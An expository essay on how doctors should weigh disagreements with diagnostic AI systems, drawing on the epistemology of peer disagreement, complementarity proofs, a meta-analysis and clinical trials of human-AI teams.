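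The Total Evidence View is harder to apply, because it depends on whether the expert or the algorithm handled the evidence better. A doctor can recheck their own reading of a scan, but can't check how a neural network processed the same image. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) relates this to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of a novice who has to choose between two experts. The doctor's position is odder, because the doctor is one of the two experts and also has to choose between them.

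Deferring completely to an adviser is a mistake when you have relevant information that she lacks. Elga imagines that he has seeded the clouds, while his forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. Even if he trusts her judgement completely, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Let *P* be his probability, *P′* the adviser's, and *X* the extra information that only he has. Elga calls an adviser an "expert" if he should set *P*(rain | adviser has *P′*) equal to *P′*(rain), and a "guru" if he should set it equal to *P′*(rain | *X*).

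The seeded clouds are a broken-leg case, and Elga's formula describes how to handle one. He could phone a human forecaster and ask for the probability given *X*, but a program can supply it only if it accepts *X* as an input. Software that reads only mammograms can't calculate the probability of cancer given that the outlined spot is a surgical scar. The radiologist has to estimate how much difference the scar makes, so part of the decision still depends on the person whose judgement was supposed to be weaker.

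Elga also extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse than oneself. After a disagreement, one should be as confident as one would have been, before studying the case, of being right in a disagreement of that kind. The kind matters because the clinician in the running example is usually wrong in disagreements overall, but usually right in those where only the algorithm flags disease. Elga offers no method for rating advisers, which he considers a huge question that differs from field to field, so rating an algorithm is left to whoever can measure its errors.

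### Deferring to a better system

Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that doctors will have an obligation to follow AI systems that are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are. They reason that a general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist in reading such scans. If a system surpasses the specialist in all the same respects, the specialist should adopt its conclusion. They allow that other considerations may outweigh this obligation, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

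The argument is about future systems, and it assumes that the system is more reliable than the doctor. Without that assumption, the doctor may be like the person who seeded the clouds. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal disease in which a program had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They note that the gap between the program and the clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes. So even if the obligation is real, it is weaker for a doctor who has the full file than for one who has only the image.

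Bjerring and Busch worry mainly that deferring to AI would conflict with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient are supposed to share information and reach a decision together. They imagine a patient, Mary, for whom a neural network calculates a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer, based on correlations among hundreds of variables that no scientist can explain. Her doctor meets the obligation to defer and gives her the bad news, but can offer no justification except that the network is usually right. Bjerring and Busch don't try to resolve this conflict. They are less worried about patients' values, because a doctor and patient can reject a recommended treatment that goes against what the patient wants.

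Mary could reasonably accept a good track record as a reason, but the network's overall record may not be the relevant one. If her doctor had independently judged her risk to be low, she would need to know how often women develop this cancer when the network gives 92% *and* a doctor disagrees. That rate can be far from 92% even if the network is perfectly calibrated, as the previous section showed.

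Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered a case in which neither side is known to be better. As Pozzi and colleagues recount it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think deferring would seem reasonable, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But the dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that answer. They also worry that doctors might defer to protect themselves, because a dermatologist who wrongly rejects the algorithm's answer looks irresponsible, while one who wrongly accepts it has an excuse.

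Learning from several experts is only a limited reason to trust an algorithm, because it can cancel out the quirks of individual doctors but not mistakes they all make. Averaging doesn't help the dermatologist either. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) argues against treating algorithms as peers, but describes one way to do it, which is to add the two sets of probabilities and rescale them. If the dermatologist gives melanoma 80% and a harmless mole 20%, and the algorithm gives the reverse, the result is 50% for each. The decision then depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to remove a harmless mole.

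### Keeping the right to overrule

Under many guidelines, a human should make the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues list statements to this effect from the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the Montreal Declaration, and EU law has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. The main reason is responsibility, since it seems unfair to hold people answerable for decisions they could not have stopped.

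The guidelines conflict less with Bjerring and Busch than they seem to, because they address who may act, while Bjerring and Busch are concerned with what a doctor should believe. A doctor can have the right to override a program even if using that right would be unreasonable in most disagreements.

Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't tell doctors when to overrule an AI. One guideline lets doctors overrule a prediction "when necessary" without explaining when that is, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still comply. As an example of the danger, they cite a rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a member of staff overruled a computerized safety system. They acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented, so it is unknown how often a right to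 override harms patients.

### Asking another doctor

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose that a doctor must get a second opinion from another doctor if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts their own. If the two diagnoses match, nobody needs to do anything more.

Their argument starts from how two doctors settle a disagreement. Each gives reasons and challenges the other's, and one may persuade the other or both may decide they need more tests. An AI system can't take part in this because its output won't change, however many reasons a doctor gives. They think software that highlights the features behind a prediction helps only a little, because the doctor has to interpret those features and may read their own assumptions into them. The doctor then can't confirm the system's diagnosis or adequately explain why it is wrong, but is still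 responsible for the outcome. A second doctor can exchange reasons with the first and share the responsibility.

Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the first doctor should not be allowed to adopt that diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer answer for it. The colleague can't be held responsible, but that doesn't make the diagnosis any less likely to be right, so it is still evidence. Kempt and Nagel also hold that a track record is a general argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement, which is close to the complaint that Grove and Meehl answered with their example of two revolvers.

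The rule also treats agreement as safe, although a doctor and a system with correlated errors will often be wrong together. Pozzi and colleagues make the same criticism, and call it "false confirmation" when both are wrong and their agreement reassures the doctor.

The choice of judge also matters, because a second doctor has had much the same training as the first and may make the same mistakes, as the pairs of radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial may have done. If two doctors outvote a program, their votes are therefore weaker evidence than two independent votes would be. A later section describes experiments on whether second opinions improve decisions in practice.

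Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule loses much of the speed of automated diagnosis and does little to relieve a shortage of specialists. They would waive it where there are no doctors, because an imperfect diagnosis is better than none.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) rejects asking patients to settle a disagreement between doctor and AI if they can't assess either side, and leaves the doctor responsible for acting in the patient's interests. That is sensible if the dispute is about whether a tumour is present, but less convincing if it is about which risk to run.

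### When the dispute is about treatment

Pozzi and colleagues use a dispute of that kind to criticize all three approaches. A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and mild chest pain. A scan shows a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. As many as 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung die, but clots this small may not always need treatment. Treating this patient with blood thinners is also risky because the patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

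An imaginary system called PE-TER, which generally performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker prefers to give no drugs and watch the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them.

Nobody disputes that the patient has a clot. PE-TER's output is based on how similar patients fared, while Dr. Parker has talked to this patient. Both courses are cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Deferring would ignore what Dr. Parker has learned from the patient, and overruling would discard what PE-TER adds. Asking a second doctor would take time that the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr. Parker could instead reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners as a compromise.

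The case shows that accuracy can't settle every disagreement. A patient's dread of blood thinners is not a prediction, so no record of successful predictions can outweigh it. But some of what Dr. Parker knows is predictive, and the usual doubts apply to it. Anyone can check the history of bleeding, just as anyone can check a hip cast. Her impression that the patient looks stable may be informative, or it may be noise, like the interviews that failed to make the Minnesota counsellors more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues put considerable value on experienced doctors' "gut feeling" but don't offer a way to tell good intuitions from bad ones.

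A compromise can also be worse than either side's proposal, so although it may be reasonable to split the difference between two beliefs, it doesn't follow that one should do the same with two treatments. In an invented example, a full dose causes 20 units of expected harm from bleeding whether or not the clot is dangerous. Withholding treatment causes 100 if the clot is dangerous and none if it isn't, and a short course causes 60 if it is dangerous and 15 if it isn't. If the chance of danger is 20%, the full dose and no treatment both have an expected harm of 20, while the short course has 24. With these numbers, the short course isn't the best option at any probability. If it caused only 30 when the clot is dangerous and 10 when it isn't, its expected harm at 20% would be 14, and it would be the best option.

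Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern all disagreements, because disagreements arise for too many different reasons. This conclusion is open to the same objection they raise against the guidelines on overruling. It gives doctors at the bedside no guidance except that the right response depends on the context, and it places no new limits on a doctor who is biased against algorithms.

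Still, their distinctions between sources of disagreement suggest a usable procedure, though they don't present it as one. Dr. Parker can ask whether she and PE-TER differ on the facts, in the information they have, or in how they weigh the outcomes. If they differ on the facts, such as whether there is a clot, she should go by their error rates. If she has information that PE-TER lacks, she should work out how much it should change the recommendation. If they differ on which risk is worse, the patient's preferences should count most.

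This procedure works only if Dr. Parker can tell which kind of dispute she has. If PE-TER outputs only "full dose", she may not know whether it ignored the bleeding history or considered it and still favoured treatment. In the first case, the history is a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the system left out. In the second, adjusting for the history would count it twice. Pozzi and colleagues recognize that the two cases become harder to tell apart as systems take in more kinds of evidence. A system that reported its inputs and estimated risks separately from its recommendation would remove much of the difficulty. The procedure is also slow. Dr. Parker has only one patient to consider, but a radiologist reading hundreds of scans needs a default for ordinary disagreements.

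### What a track record can justify

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take the position of someone who has to accept the final decision, such as a patient. They build on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They apply this to the process of a doctor and an algorithm working together under fixed rules. A patient is justified in accepting the result if that whole process is reliable, even if nobody can explain how the algorithm works.

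Past complementarity is evidence for this, because it suggests that the way the doctor and the program work together corrects mistakes. It isn't necessary, since a doctor who always follows a perfect program is reliable but can't improve on it. Nor is it sufficient, because two very poor judges may do better together than apart and still be poor. So Ferrario and colleagues also look for evidence that the process meets the standards of its field and that the institution trains people, monitors results and controls software updates.

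They also want the gain to justify the cost of working together. They subtract the team's error from that of the better party alone, then subtract that cost multiplied by a conversion rate, λ. Suppose a doctor makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a program makes 80, and the two together make 70. If working together takes 50 extra hours, it prevents one error for every five hours. Each hospital has to decide whether that is a good use of its doctors' time, and it expresses its answer in the value it chooses for λ.

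Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be calculated only afterwards, because the calculation requires the correct answers, and a doctor who had those wouldn't need the program. On their account, the record justifies confidence in the process but not in any single decision. That may be enough for a patient deciding whether to trust the clinic, but it doesn't help the doctor choose between the program's answer and their own when the two differ. A good overall record may come mostly from cases in which the doctor and the program agreed.

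A clinic could get closer to an answer by keeping separate records for each kind of disagreement. Each record would include the doctor's first judgement, the program's output, the final decision and the true diagnosis. The true diagnosis is the hardest to obtain. When a radiologist has rejected an alert, it may take years to emerge, and by then the clinic may be using a different version of the program.

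## When a human and an algorithm together beat either alone

Records like these also show whether a doctor and a program do better together than either does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves when this happens for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the final decision follows the doctor and the program whenever they agree. The team beats each member exactly when the doctor is right in most of the disagreements that end the doctor's way and the program is right in most of those that end the program's way.

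### Counting the cases

The proof only requires counting. When the doctor and the program agree, the final decision matches both, so the team scores the same as each of them. The team's score can differ from the program's only if the doctor overrides it. A correct override puts the team one case ahead of the program. A wrong override puts it one case behind, because on a yes-or-no question the program must have been right. Therefore:

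*team's correct answers − program's correct answers = correct overrides − wrong overrides*

The team's score differs from the doctor's only if the doctor gives way, so by the same reasoning:

*team's correct answers − doctor's correct answers = times the doctor gave way to correct advice − times the doctor gave way to wrong advice*

A doctor and a program together beat either alone when the team is more accurate than each of them. If the program is more accurate than the doctor, the team need only be compared with the program, since a team that beats the program also beats the doctor.

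The first equation accounts for the earlier broken-leg example, where overriding the formula in only 20 cases, 18 of them correctly, raised the score from 750 to 766.

The counts give every error the same weight. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, one override that prevents a miss outweighs 18 that each cause a false alarm. A hospital would therefore have to weight the counts by harm before using them.

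### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, received a program's advice and then gave a final answer. The last two columns below come from their counts of disagreements.

| Task | Doctors alone | Program alone | Together | Overrides that were right | Accepted advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
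| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |

Only the last three showed complementarity. In the knee study, 12 radiologists made 1,548 judgements and disagreed with the program 507 times. They kept their own answer in 440 of those disagreements. They were right in 202 of the 440 and the program was right in 238, which left the team 36 cases behind the program. The radiologists also sometimes changed their minds after the program had agreed with them. They abandoned a correct answer in 11 cases and fixed a mistake they had shared with the program in one, which put the team another 10 cases behind. If they had accepted 47 of the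 238 correct pieces of advice they rejected, the team would have beaten the program.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of lesions with the help of a real program. They overrode it 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. They deferred to it 1,367 times, and the program was right in 827. Both decisions were right more than half the time, and the team beat the endoscopists alone by 3 percentage points and the program alone by 7.

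Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a program that is much more accurate than doctors hinders complementarity because doctors fail to spot the cases it gets wrong. They suggest that doctors may come to rely on such a program too much and stop correcting it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation well, because doctors in the four studies without complementarity kept their own answer in between 68% and 87% of disagreements. The simpler explanation is that a more accurate program is right in most disagreements, so a doctor who can't tell which ones are the exceptions loses accuracy by overriding it.

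The seven studies are only a rough test. Five used simulated advice, and the two with real programs both showed complementarity, so the type of advice could explain some of the difference. Not every gain came from settling disagreements well, either. In the colitis study, the team got 70 more of the 4,336 judgements right than the doctors alone, and 37 of those 70 came from doctors changing their minds in cases where the program had agreed with them. A second look at the case may have helped as much as the advice did.

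The colitis study also shows that doctors can use advice poorly and still gain from it. They rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The team still did better than the program alone because the program was wrong in even more of the cases where they overrode it.

### Relying on each side in the right cases

Counting how often teams succeed doesn't show what makes success possible. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, modelled this using cases of several types, with the person and the algorithm each having a typical error on each type. The final judgement gives the person some weight between 0 and 1 and the algorithm the rest. In one of their examples, a doctor and an algorithm rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the patients are split evenly between two types.

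| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team does best because the doctor has more influence on the patients whom the doctor judges better. If the two weights were swapped, the average error would be 0.80, worse than either alone. If the doctor had the same weight for every patient, the average error would be between 0.50 and 0.75, so the team could never beat the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues proved that complementarity is impossible with any fixed weight, and also when one side is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

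Their general condition is

(*H* − *A*) × average *w* < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*)

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and the algorithm's is lower. The person's weight on a given type of case is *w*, and *a* − *h* is the algorithm's error minus the person's on that type. The left side is the error added by giving the person any weight. The right side, a covariance, is the error removed by giving the person more weight in the cases where the person is better. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the team's error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's, at 0.45 instead of 0.50. If the algorithm's error fell by 0.10 on both types and nothing else changed, the left side would also be 0.175, and the team would be no better than the algorithm.

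The result about fixed weights assumes that, on each type of case, the team's error lies between its members' errors. This is reasonable for yes-or-no decisions, where the final answer has to be either the doctor's or the algorithm's. The assumption can fail for numerical estimates. If the doctor's estimate is too high and the algorithm's is too low, a plain average may be closer to the truth than either.

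Complementarity also leaves some patients worse off. Type 2 patients have an average error of 0.46 with the team, compared with 0.35 with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues proved that in their model, complementarity always means that at least one group does worse with the team than with the person alone. If every group did better with the team, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type of case, and then the team could not beat the algorithm. The harm to one group would be a fairness problem if the types corresponded to race or income.

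### Why confidence alone can't guarantee it

Doctors don't usually know which types of case they judge better than an algorithm. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's impossibility result, described earlier, shows that following whichever of the two is more confident is not guaranteed to work if the rule for choosing between them uses no information about how often they are wrong together.

An invented example shows how such a rule can fail. A doctor and an algorithm each give every one of 140 patients either a 90% or a 20% chance of disease. Both give 90% to 90 patients, who all have the disease. Both give 20% to 30 patients, 8 of whom have it. The remaining 20 patients are all healthy. For ten of them, the doctor gives 90% and the algorithm 20%, and for the other ten it is the reverse. Both are calibrated, and each gets 122 patients right. But following whichever is more confident means calling all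 20 disputed patients ill, which gets only 112 right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

Records of the pair's past disagreements would show that the disputed patients are usually healthy. Clearing all 20 would get 132 right, more than either side alone. So Peng and colleagues proved that calibrated confidence is not enough to ensure complementarity, not that complementarity is rare. They recommend collecting records of past disagreements because nobody can guarantee that a person's and an algorithm's errors are independent. Campagner and colleagues allow for another possibility, that whoever makes the final decision uses facts about the case that neither probability reflects.

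### How much a weaker judge can add

A person who is less accurate than an algorithm can still improve its answers if the two make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this with 145 people and five neural networks, who classified distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects. A statistical model combined the answers and confidence ratings of two people, two networks, or one of each. The underlying scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks.

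Let *m* be how well the stronger judge separates the right answer from the wrong ones, *h* the same for the weaker judge, and ρ the correlation between them. In their model, the square of the pair's combined strength is

(*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)

The square of the pair's strength equals *m*² plus (*h* − ρ*m*)² / (1 − ρ²), where the second term is the weaker judge's contribution. A judge with 70% of the stronger one's strength raises the pair's strength by about 5% if the correlation is 0.4, but adds nothing if it is 0.7. Even a clearly weaker judge can therefore help a little if the two make different enough mistakes.

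Steyvers and colleagues called a human-network pair complementary only if it beat each member alone, a pair of people and a pair of networks. By their formula, adding a second, equally strong network that has a correlation of 0.7 with the first raises strength by about 8%. A person would need at least 79% of the network's strength to be a better addition, or 42% if the person's errors were unrelated to the network's. In their experiment too, complementarity appeared only in a fairly narrow range where people and networks performed at similar levels.

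These gains are probably close to the most possible from the judges' answers, because a computer combined the answers using its estimates of each judge's reliability. It also used people's ratings of their own confidence as low, medium or high. On the most distorted pictures, when the computer had the networks' answers but not their confidence scores, adding people's ratings raised accuracy from 64% to 69%. In most workplaces, the person combines the answers and has to guess how reliable the algorithm is.

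### The average over 106 experiments

On average, a human and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

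The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the team outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI did, the team performed worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54. The seven clinical studies follow the same pattern. The program was stronger than the doctors in all four failures, and the doctors were at least slightly better in all three successes.

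In a set of experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for two tasks, the human-AI team beat both people and the AI alone on only one of them. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

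Another possible reason is that people can notice their own doubts but can't observe the AI's in the same way. Someone who outperforms the AI mainly needs to know when to accept its advice, and if they do so mainly when unsure, they will often be replacing a wrong answer. A weaker person needs to know when to override the AI, which requires recognizing that it is wrong. In all seven clinical studies, doctors who deferred to the AI were right to do so more than half the time, but overrides were right that often in only three.

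Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, showed a gain (*g* = +0.19), but there were few of them and the gain was not statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change the result. A later section covers a re-analysis that looked at feedback and learning.

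The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly used much weaker systems than today's. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so other arrangements are almost untested. The results varied so much that the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. Picking the human or the AI as the better performer after seeing the results may slightly exaggerate the shortfall, because the one that got lucky is more likely to be picked.

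### Comparisons with current models

Experiments with large language models have mostly found that doctors do better with the model than without it, but don't outperform the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with a model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2025 trial summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 helped physicians with patient-management decisions, but they took longer and didn't outperform GPT-4 alone.

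In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors' scores rose from 75% with conventional resources to 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when they answered after it. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the teams. When doctors answered first, their answers seemed to influence the AI's supposedly independent assessment, which would have reduced the benefit of a separate opinion.

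The gaps have been larger with newer models. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) tested 42 orthopaedic doctors on 40 rare diseases. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions before and after receiving a model's answer with its sources.

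| Study and model | Doctors alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 77% | 58% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mid-career doctors | 42% | 90% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, senior doctors | 59% | 90% | 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout with retrieved sources | 71% | 88% | 83% |

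In the kidney trial, the model gave the correct diagnosis in 178 cases that the clinicians had first got wrong, but they accepted it in only 85. Only one of their 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Relying on the model too little therefore led to far more wrong diagnoses than relying on it too much.

Before-and-after studies can exaggerate how much the advice helps. In the kidney trial, clinicians who were about to receive AI suggestions got 25% right on their first attempt, compared with 37% in the group without AI. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. The studies by Li and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues had no group without AI, so their doctors' starting scores may be too low for the same reason. The comparison between the team and the model alone doesn't depend on those starting scores.

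A more serious limitation is that the doctors worked from written cases, which usually gave them no facts that the model lacked. They could still reason better than the model, but without a patient to examine, they had little chance of finding a decisive fact it didn't have. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as tasks became more realistic and clinicians more experienced. Some of those comparisons involved older models, but accuracy on tidy written cases may still overstate a model's lead in a clinic.

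### What a wider gap does to overrides

Large gaps in accuracy between algorithms and doctors are no longer unusual. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports a system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, a lead similar to GPT-5's in the kidney trial. As an algorithm's lead grows, it leaves fewer errors for a doctor to correct, and a larger share of the doctor's disagreements with it are mistakes.

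Suppose a doctor gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. When the algorithm disagrees, the doctor keeps a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, which is fairly good judgement. The table shows how this doctor's results change as the algorithm improves.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Only the doctor is right | Only the algorithm is right | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Team's accuracy |
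|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 160 | 48 | 64 | 88.4% |
| 95% | 30 | 180 | 24 | 72 | 90.2% |

The doctor's judgement stays the same, but its effect goes from adding 40 correct answers to losing 48. The team's accuracy still rises throughout, so a hospital that compared the team only with the unaided doctor would see steady improvement and would not notice the loss.

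As the algorithm's lead in accuracy over the doctor grows, the doctor has to be more selective about overriding it for the two together to beat the algorithm alone. The doctor's selectivity can be measured as the chance of keeping a correct answer divided by the chance of keeping a wrong one. This ratio must exceed the number of cases only the algorithm gets right divided by the number only the doctor gets right. In the table, that threshold rises from 1 to 2.7 and then to 6, while the doctor's ratio stays at 2.

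In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where only they had been right, and in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where only the model had been right. They were 1.8 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one, but they needed a ratio of at least 3.6 to match the model's accuracy.

Even when the algorithm is much more accurate than the doctors, overrides can still help if doctors make far fewer of them. If a doctor overrode the 95%-accurate algorithm in only 10 of 1,000 cases, each time because of a fact that anyone could check, and was right in 9 of them, the team's accuracy would rise to 95.8%.

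## How experts weigh advice that contradicts them

An expert who disagrees with an algorithm doesn't have to choose between obeying it and ignoring it. When the judgement is a number, the expert can also move part of the way. Psychologists measure this movement with the weight of advice. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate, and then

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

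Suppose a doctor expects a patient to spend 10 days in hospital, a program predicts 20, and the doctor settles on 13. The doctor has moved 3 days out of a possible 10, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the doctor had stayed at 10, and 1 if the doctor had switched to 20.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. When neither the doctor nor the program tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and two-thirds if the program's average squared error is half the doctor's and their errors are independent. A yes-or-no decision has no halfway point, so researchers instead count how often people switch to the advice.

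### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments on how people treat algorithms seem to conflict. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students, and then to choose whether to tie their pay to a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

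Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured the weight of advice in *Algorithm Appreciation* and found that lay people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. A group of national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

These results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the model make mistakes, while most of Logg and colleagues' participants had no record to judge the algorithm by. The researchers also measured different things. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.4 values its advice, but might still choose their own forecast if they had to pick one. The finding about professionals matters more for high-stakes decisions, but it came from one kind of expert.

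### Radiologists with a better adviser

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined how 227 professional radiologists used AI advice on chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The program, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether each condition needed treatment or follow-up.

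Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists, and a mistake they shared would count as correct.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without AI advice, and with or without the patient's history. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI advice and then read them again with it. In the second and third versions, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's judgement of the same case with and without advice.

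The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the program lacked. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the program's predictions and a radiologist's judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

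Seeing the program's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to them, shrinking the average gap by 18%. If every radiologist had moved the same proportion of the way, that would be a weight of advice of about 0.18. The radiologists had seen the program's track record and 50 examples of its output beforehand, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The program's predictions helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped when radiologists would have been unsure on their own, and did harm when radiologists would have been confident that the condition was absent.

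To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence much less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist alone puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the program's prediction is nine times as common among people who have the condition as among people who don't. If the radiologist's evidence and the program's are independent, the radiologist should move to 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves only to 34%.

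Giving the program too little weight can't explain why its advice sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who should go from 20% to 69% but stops at 34% has still moved in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also mistakenly treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues modelled this double counting.

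Treating a program's prediction as fresh evidence can move a radiologist's estimate the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the program gives one of them a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, the prediction is evidence for the condition, because 30% is higher than 10%. But a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 60% might do better to treat the prediction as a sign that the shadow is less worrying than it looks. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will go above 60%. The radiologists' average answers fit this account. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

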